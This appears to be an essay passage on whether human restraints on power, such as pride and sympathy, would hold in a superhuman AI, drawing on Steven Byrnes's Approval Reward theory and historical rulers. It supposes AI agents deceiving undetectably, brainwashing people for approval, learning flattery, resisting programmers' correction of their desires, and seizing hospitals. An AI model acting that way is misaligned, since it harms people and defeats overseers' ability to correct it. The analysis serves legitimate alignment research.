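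A strong moral identity may protect people, but in the student experiment the protection was one point out of ten, measured minutes after a writing exercise. No experiment has tested whether it would last in people randomly assigned to hold great power for thirty years.

### Who gets to the top

Some people in history have held great power for thirty years, but they were not a random sample. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* describes research in which people who were manipulative, narcissistic and callous also scored low on honesty and humility. Such people will do almost anything for wealth and dominance, so they are likely to be overrepresented among those who seize power.

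Selection can mislead researchers even in a laboratory. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners, and the guards soon began abusing the prisoners. But as the Star Tribune points out, the students had all answered an advertisement for a study of prison life. When other psychologists later ran similar advertisements, some mentioning prison life and some not, the people who answered the prison version were more aggressive and less empathetic. Zimbardo's team had also encouraged the guards to be tough.

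A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the distortion could be. If 20% of people would become tyrants when nobody could stop them, and these people were ten times as likely as others to win absolute power, they would make up 71% of those who win it. If they also stayed in power for 25 years on average, and the others for eight, 89% of the absolute rulers in power at any one time would be tyrants. An observer might conclude that power corrupts almost everyone, even though 80% of people would not become tyrants.

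Hereditary rulers avoid part of this problem because they get power by birth. Jigme Singye Wangchuck became king of Bhutan in 1972, at 16, when his father died. In 1998 he gave up running the government and gave the national assembly the power to remove a king by a two-thirds vote. He abdicated in 2006, at 51, and the country held its first parliamentary elections soon afterwards. Many of his subjects had asked him not to change anything. He is better evidence for an internal bound than Washington, since he had more power and less pressure to give it up.

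But in the early 1990s, under the same king, about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people fled or were forced out of Bhutan. Like Washington, he seems to have been far more restrained about his own rank than about what happened to people with little power to resist. Betzig's survey includes many hereditary kings, so inheriting power instead of fighting for it evidently doesn't make rulers gentle.

### Even despots had something to fear

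No ruler has been entirely free of external bounds. A despot has to sleep and needs other people to carry out his orders. Lumen Learning, a textbook publisher, notes that even Hitler held mass rallies to keep the public on his side, and that Soviet leaders did much the same every May Day. After Germany invaded in 1941, Stalin withdrew to his country house, and his colleagues went there to ask him to lead the war effort. One of them, Anastas Mikoyan, recalled that Stalin seemed to think they had come to arrest him.

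This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. Diocletian, Washington and Lee all had something to fear as well as whatever restrained them from within, so nobody can tell how they would have acted without the fear. Bad behaviour is somewhat more informative. Leopold treated people terribly in the Congo while parliament, the newspapers and foreign governments could still make trouble for him, so his internal bounds were too weak even when combined with external checks. An agent with his motives and nothing to fear would presumably do at least as much harm.

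However, fear also causes some of the harm that despots do. Stalin may have killed so many officials partly because he thought they would turn on him in a war, and a superhuman agent would have no such fear of humans. It might behave more like the kings with the largest harems, who took what they wanted because they could, or it might want nothing that humans had.

Many people with ordinary human drives have done great harm with far less than absolute power, so human motives don't reliably restrain whoever has them. History also suggests that some people can give up a great deal of power without much pressure. But we can't tell from history what share of people would stay restrained if nobody could ever stop them, or how to recognise those people in advance. An artificial agent built with human-like drives might resemble the people who did harm or the ones who showed restraint.

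## Whether human restraints would carry over to a superhuman agent

Guilt, discomfort at being ahead, satiation and sincere humility might still restrain someone who fears nobody. Programmers can't simply copy these restraints into an artificial agent, because nobody knows exactly how the brain produces them. Steven Byrnes thinks most human social motives grow out of a few innate rewards over years of learning. If he is right, programmers could copy the rewards, but the restraints would also depend on what the agent learned later.

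### From a simple reward to pride

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts, as a supporter explains in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. The "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, builds knowledge from experience. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of mostly fixed circuits that evolved long ago. It sends the rewards from which the rest of the brain learns what to want.

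These fixed circuits contain no concept of a colleague or a promotion. Yet someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist she admires feels ashamed at once. Her genes can't have specified which brain cells would come to represent "important scientist". Byrnes concludes that status itself is too abstract for genes to specify as an innate goal. A boy who wants to be a film star and a girl who wants to sit at the popular table may never have thought about status, or noticed that they want similar things.

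In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes 2024), he suggests that the brain rewards something simpler. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and touch, and so signal that a person is present. Other circuits learn which thoughts go with innate reactions such as pleasure and fear. Because the thought "she is happy" overlaps with the thought "I am happy", it briefly sets off some of the same signals, and the steering subsystem can use these as a rough reading of her feelings. In simplified form, the reward is

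*R = a × f × e*.

Here *e* is how pleased the other person seems (negative if she seems displeased), *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and *a* is bodily arousal, which rises with the apparent stakes. Byrnes calls the result Sympathy Reward if she is thinking about something else and Approval Reward if she is thinking about you.

Approval Reward leads people who have enjoyed approval to seek more of it by trying to win others' future admiration. They can also get a little of the reward immediately by imagining that approval, and Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day without noticing. For example, a woman cycling to work in the rain may briefly picture how her cycling friends would see her. Over the years she comes to think of herself as someone who cycles in any weather, and feels proud as she rides, even when she is alone.

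Approval Reward can't explain why some people enjoy being feared, because a frightened person isn't pleased. Byrnes attributes dominance to a separate "drive to feel feared", which gives a reward when someone else seems afraid or submissive. A rat, for example, shows submission by rolling onto its back. Such a drive could have evolved because an animal that others submit to gets first choice of food and mates without fighting. *Social status part 2/2* adds that the drive's strength varies a lot between people. If the two drives are separate, programmers could give an agent one without the other.

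This model explains some internal bounds better than others. Guilt could come from sympathy for a friend and from imagining her blame. Humility could come from imagining the approval of people who value it. Someone might dislike being ahead because he feels sorry for those behind. But the formula doesn't produce satiation, because each new admirer adds to the reward no matter how many there already are. Programmers who wanted a satiation point would have to add one.

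The Asterisk essay says that the theory is far from validated in its details. It cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, and other studies that found circuits for loneliness and mating in the hypothalamus. These findings make it more plausible that the brain has innate social drives there, but they don't show that any circuit rewards approval or that pride develops from such a circuit.

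### A pessimist and an optimist

The pessimist and the optimist in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, who disagree about Lee Kuan Yew, are arguing about whether an agent with Approval Reward would behave well once it was far more powerful than humans. The pessimist argues roughly as follows:

1. People follow norms largely because they imagine getting caught and feeling ashamed. Byrnes notices this in himself when he is tempted to lie.
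2. They imagine it because getting caught is at least slightly plausible.
3. A superhuman agent could think of lies that nobody could possibly detect.
4. It would therefore have nothing to hold it back.

The pessimist adds that an agent that wanted admiration would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more than any human can now. On this view, Approval Reward encourages cooperation only among people of similar power, who can catch and shame each other.

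The optimist rejects the first step because Approval Reward also leads to pride, which doesn't require a real audience. Some people try to act as Jesus or a cartoon character would want them to, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character. The pessimist objects that some people write stories in which their favourite character compliments them, but the optimist thinks this is very rare.

Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, explains how pride could keep someone from manipulating even a real person. In the example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers this plan, he imagines how Hugh would react to it *now*, and the imagined Hugh is appalled. The scores in the table are invented.

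| Alex's plan | Hugh's approval once the plan has worked | Hugh's reaction to the plan now, as Alex imagines it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 5 | 5 |
| Trick Hugh | 8 | −6 |
| Brainwash Hugh | 10 | −10 |

If Alex cared only about Hugh's future approval, he would brainwash Hugh. If he goes by how he imagines Hugh would react, he tells the truth. Byrnes adapted this idea from the AI researcher Abram Demski, who discussed a similar fix for an agent that can rewrite its own scoring system. Such an agent won't rewrite the system to give itself a perfect score if it judges that plan by its current system.

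Real people care about both columns, though. Suppose that Alex multiplies Hugh's future approval by *w* and adds the imagined reaction. He prefers brainwashing to telling the truth if

*10w − 10 > 5w + 5*,

which is true when *w* is above 3. Now suppose that he could alter Hugh's brain to feel 1,000 units of approval instead of 10. Brainwashing would then win whenever *w* was above about 0.015. A superhuman agent could keep finding bigger prizes like this, so its pride would have to grow with the prize or rule out some plans completely. Byrnes acknowledges that Alex might deceive Hugh anyway if other considerations outweighed his pride.

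The optimist also reexamines Byrnes's own honesty. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind much, yet he hardly minds annoying people by publicly disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. He seems to be protecting his image of himself as honest and correct. This evidence is one man's introspection, but some people in the private sharing experiments also gave when they had little to fear.

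The pessimist then suggests that even pride needs occasional contact with people who can object. The optimist hopes that programmers could find out why humans need this contact and build an agent that doesn't. Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designers set them up correctly.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay about Alex and Hugh was less hopeful, pointing out that nothing corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is actually good. The commenter also suspected that some people do good partly because their intelligence is limited, and said programmers couldn't rely on that limit in an AI because somebody else would copy the design and remove it. Byrnes replied that he only needs there to be a few people who sometimes act on their self-image when they are confident that nobody will find out, or even that those they love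 will despise them for it. Their existence would show that a brain can work this way, and he could then try to learn how.

Byrnes's pessimist also worries that an agent could gradually change society's norms. An agent that wanted everyone to feel pleasure, and also wanted to follow norms, might shift them until people accepted a life of drugged bliss. One that wanted admiration could shift them towards worshipping it. The optimist answers that an agent with foresight and pride in its conduct would notice what it was doing and disapprove. Byrnes thinks this failure is possible but that programmers could avoid it by balancing the motives correctly, though nobody yet knows what the right balance is.

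### Why both learning and not learning are dangerous

An agent can learn facts without changing what it wants. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda doesn't give someone a new desire, but trying a new hobby and enjoying it does. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes 2025) examines whether a brain-like AGI should go on learning what to want, and finds serious problems either way.

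Suppose that an agent dislikes flattering people, with a feeling of −10, but that each time it does so, their approval gives it a reward of 5. Suppose also that its feeling moves a tenth of the way towards the reward each time. After *n* flatteries, it feels

*5 − 15 × 0.9^n*.

An agent that learns from its programmers' approval might still slightly dislike flattery after flattering them ten times, but begin to like it after the eleventh. The programmers meant their approval to teach good behaviour, but it has taught the agent to flatter. A more capable agent could learn to get approval by worse methods, such as kidnapping people's families.

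If the programmers stop this kind of learning after five flatteries, the feeling stays at about −3.9. But the agent keeps learning facts, and its old feelings may not fit new situations. Byrnes gives the example of persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up his faith, which is partly like helping him and partly like manipulating him. A human would keep consulting her feelings until she reached a view. An agent whose feelings had stopped developing might pick an answer almost at random, refuse to act, or think about the case in new terms that it had no feelings about.

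Lessons in humility could lose their meaning in the same way. An office assistant can understand that it shouldn't claim more deference than its colleagues. It is much harder to say what this rule requires of a thousand copies of an agent that makes every hospital's diagnoses.

Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being offering him a small bubble tea for his wife if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though he will never meet them and nobody will ever know, because the thought of their suffering hurts him now. The brain seems to stop learning in some situations but not others. In 2025, Byrnes suggested that people learn compassion mainly when others are physically present, and don't unlearn it when they are absent. By 2026, he no longer thought that this pause in learning was what made people kind. A pause alone can just as easily preserve a phobia.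 The important factor in the alien example is that his reward depends on whether he *believes* the aliens are happy.

Byrnes now leans towards letting the agent keep learning, as humans do, and hopes it would use its foresight to protect the values it cared about. But an agent that wants approval may choose whom it learns from. Byrnes thinks powerful people surround themselves with flatterers partly because approval feels good, and that their subordinates flatter them because they want the approval of someone important. An agent that did the same as these powerful people would learn mostly from people who praised it.

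### What language models can tell us

One commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay thought he overstated the role of innate instincts. The commenter argued that much of morality must come from culture, because for most of history people saw slaves suffering every day and hardly anyone objected. The commenter added that language models such as Claude already reason about unfamiliar moral cases using intuitions learned from text and later training. If so, an agent might learn restraint without a copy of the brain's reward circuits. Byrnes had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that such cases aren't really new to the models because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

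Byrnes agrees that language models behave somewhat as if they had Approval Reward, and thinks this is because they learn by imitating people who have it. In 2024, Qiaozhu Mei, Matthew Jackson and two colleagues had versions of ChatGPT play the dictator game and similar games. Where the chatbots differed from typical human players, they tended to be more generous and cooperative.

How the chatbots shared money in these games is weak evidence about how a brain-like AGI would behave. A chatbot may share because people usually write that sharing is right, whereas a brain-like AGI would keep learning from its own rewards. The chatbots also had no power over anybody, and the games didn't test whether they wanted to outrank people.

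The Asterisk essay concedes that Byrnes's model may not matter much for AI safety if language models themselves lead to AGI. Byrnes doesn't expect them to, but many researchers disagree, and language models already solve open problems in mathematics.

### Two ways to become proud of something

Since Byrnes relies on pride to restrain an agent, it matters what the agent would be proud of. He describes two ways a man named Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine, so he learns about it and enjoys their real or imagined approval. In the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out loving wine, then finds other wine lovers exciting, comes to admire them, and feels proud to be the sort of person they would like.

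The person-first route looks easier to build. Programmers could choose whose approval the agent wanted, perhaps with software that recognizes that person on video. But they couldn't easily control what the agent did to get it. Suppose Hugh approves of 100 things the agent does, of which 90 are honest and ten are lies he didn't notice. "Be honest" explains 90 of these rewards, but "make Hugh think I'm honest" explains all 100. Byrnes also expects the agent to learn to *seem* honest first, because people react immediately to how someone comes across. He thinks this route would produce an agent with an ordinary status drive, willing to lie, cheat and steal for approval.

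Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route. An agent that hated confusion and loved understanding might come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in being honest and clear itself. Byrnes thinks this is how he became so scrupulous about honesty. He would like to build what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would study the dangers of superhuman AI and tell people what it found, even if they didn't want to hear it. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but it is currently his favourite because the alternatives he can think of seem even worse.

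Pride in honesty would restrain only some kinds of status seeking. An agent that took pride in its honesty wouldn't boast falsely or trick people into admiring it, but it might still want everyone to know that it was right. Many scholars who care deeply about truth also care who gets the credit. One critic suspects that truth-seeking people subconsciously choose their subjects for status. Byrnes replies that people sometimes stand up for a principle even though they expect everyone to scorn them. He also says that he wouldn't want to be benevolent dictator of the universe, because the responsibility terrifies him, but a superhuman agent might find it less daunting.

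It is less clear what enjoyment would lead an agent to take pride in humility. Perhaps it could enjoy being surprised by people's ideas, which would give it a reason to let them think for themselves.

### Whether evolution had any reason to build a stop

Human restraint may also depend on checks from other people, because it evolved alongside those checks. Suppose the men in a band always unite to stop anyone who rises above a rank of 10. One man inherits a satiation point of 12 and another has none. Both end up at 10 and leave the same number of children, so natural selection favours neither. The satiation point could therefore disappear over many generations, and its loss would matter only if someone appeared whom the band couldn't stop.

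This argument is weaker if bands killed men who gained too much power, as Richard Wrangham thinks they did. A man who restrained himself would then live longer. But fear could restrain him just as well, and he could still seize power when it was safe.

Suppose a man who takes the top position has two more surviving children, and one who dies trying has four fewer. The risk of death is 10% on one occasion in ten and 80% on the others.

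| What he does | Average gain per occasion, in children |
|---|---|
| Never tries | 0 |
| Tries only when it is safe | 0.14 |
| Also tries on 5% of the dangerous occasions, by mistake | 0.01 |
| Also tries on 10% of the dangerous occasions, by mistake | −0.11 |

A man who judges danger perfectly does best by trying when it is safe. But if he misjudges more than about 5.6% of the dangerous occasions, he does better never to try. So natural selection could have favoured a real internal bound because our ancestors were poor judges of danger.

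Byrnes explains Approval Reward in a similar way. A perfect planner would help others only when it benefited, but people are not perfect planners. People who can't feel pain are often careless about injuries even when they know the consequences, and people who had to calculate the value of every friendship would probably be careless about friends. So it can be better for people to want approval for its own sake. Byrnes doesn't think this reasoning applies to AGIs, which would plan much better.

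Evolution may have given people some genuine restraint, but our ancestors competed for prizes like extra meat or another wife. None of them could win the whole world, so there is no reason to expect human restraint to be strong enough to resist that prize. The designers of a superhuman agent have more freedom than natural selection, because a restraint they build in doesn't have to benefit the agent. They could make it much stronger than it is in humans, though they couldn't safely test it with the whole world at stake.

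### Whether humans would count as peers

Byrnes now thinks that how much people want someone's approval depends more on how important and high-stakes the interaction feels (the *a* in the formula) than on how much they like or admire that person. He previously thought that liking and admiration mattered most. An employee may care a lot what his boss thinks even if he likes her only mildly. Byrnes's nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolized him.

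Humans might matter to a superhuman agent about as much as the four-year-old did to the boy. If humans could neither harm it nor offer it anything it needed, *a* could fall close to zero, and it would stop finding human approval rewarding. The agent would then have little reason to brainwash us into admiring it, but it would also feel less sympathy, less guilt and less pride in treating people well. It might care more about the approval of other superhuman agents, or of its own copies. One commenter on the essay about Alex and Hugh worried that copies seeking each other's approval could drift away from human values together.

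Designers could try to prevent this by setting *a* directly, so that the agent always reacted strongly to people, and by using detectors for human faces and voices to identify who counts. They would have to avoid making the detectors too broad, since an agent that cared about dolls and teddy bears might be satisfied with their admiration or spend resources on them that humans needed.

But whom a person cares about depends on more than detectors. In Byrnes's account, people constantly decide, mostly without noticing, whether to feel for someone or shut them out, and they tend to choose whichever feels better. An agent that found human suffering painful might help the people suffering, or it might learn to stop thinking about them.

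### Whether the agent would keep its restraints

A person can't easily remove his own conscience, but an artificial agent might be able to edit its code or build a successor that has no conscience. Byrnes, however, expects most agents to protect their desires, because an agent that stops wanting something is less likely to achieve it. For example, a man who has spent years working for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him feel at peace with the world as it is. People also protect their desires by avoiding temptation. Byrnes has never smoked, for example, because he doesn't want to become addicted.

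An agent could protect good desires in this way, but it could also stop its programmers from correcting bad ones. It also might not want to protect all its desires equally. Suppose an agent wants admiration but feels uncomfortable about being ahead of others. If it sees the discomfort as an obstacle, it may remove the feeling, just as a musician might take a pill for stage fright. But if it is proud of its modesty, it will want to stay modest.

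Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is the main source of what people want to *want*. They would like to have the desires that the people they admire would respect. An agent built this way would keep its restraint only as long as its imagined audience valued restraint. People also often welcome changes in their desires, and look back on them as signs of growing wiser. Byrnes expects his proposals to survive self-modification if they work at all, but says he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

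### Choosing which drives to build in

Programmers don't have to copy the whole of human nature. Byrnes doesn't want AGIs with teenage angst, bloodlust or a desire for status, and he would leave out several of the drives he has identified.

| Drive | Effect in people | What Byrnes would do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | Wanting friends to be happy | Keep it, but not so strong that it overrides everything else |
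| Approval Reward | Helpfulness, pride, following norms, seeking prestige | Keep it, and combine it with a love of understanding |
| Schadenfreude Reward | Enjoying an enemy's suffering | Leave it out, or keep it very weak |
| Provocation Reward | Wanting to pick fights with enemies | Leave it out, or keep it very weak |
| Drive to feel feared | Seeking dominance | Leave it out, since he sees no use for it in making AI safe |

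Schadenfreude and provocation depend on treating someone as an enemy, so programmers could remove both by keeping *f* positive for everyone. Byrnes thinks the agent could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But people seem to understand others' emotions partly by briefly feeling them. An agent that had never felt spite might fail to recognize it, so it might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

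An agent without the drive to feel feared would have one less motive for dominance, but it could still have others. If it wanted to cure a disease, or to be admired for curing it, it might take control of the hospitals if people got in its way.

Prestige seeking is harder to leave out because it comes from the same reward as the pride that might restrain an agent. Byrnes would still let the agent want approval from real people because this can encourage respect for democratic fairness, although it can also encourage flattery and brainwashing. Programmers could try to make the agent's pride stronger than its wish for admiration, but nobody knows how to adjust the strength of each separately.

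People's drives differ in strength, and in some people, pride in their honesty is much stronger than the desire for applause. Byrnes plans to study personality research to find out how such differences arise. He thinks genes explain a large part of them, and that programmers could learn from the genes' effects which settings to change.
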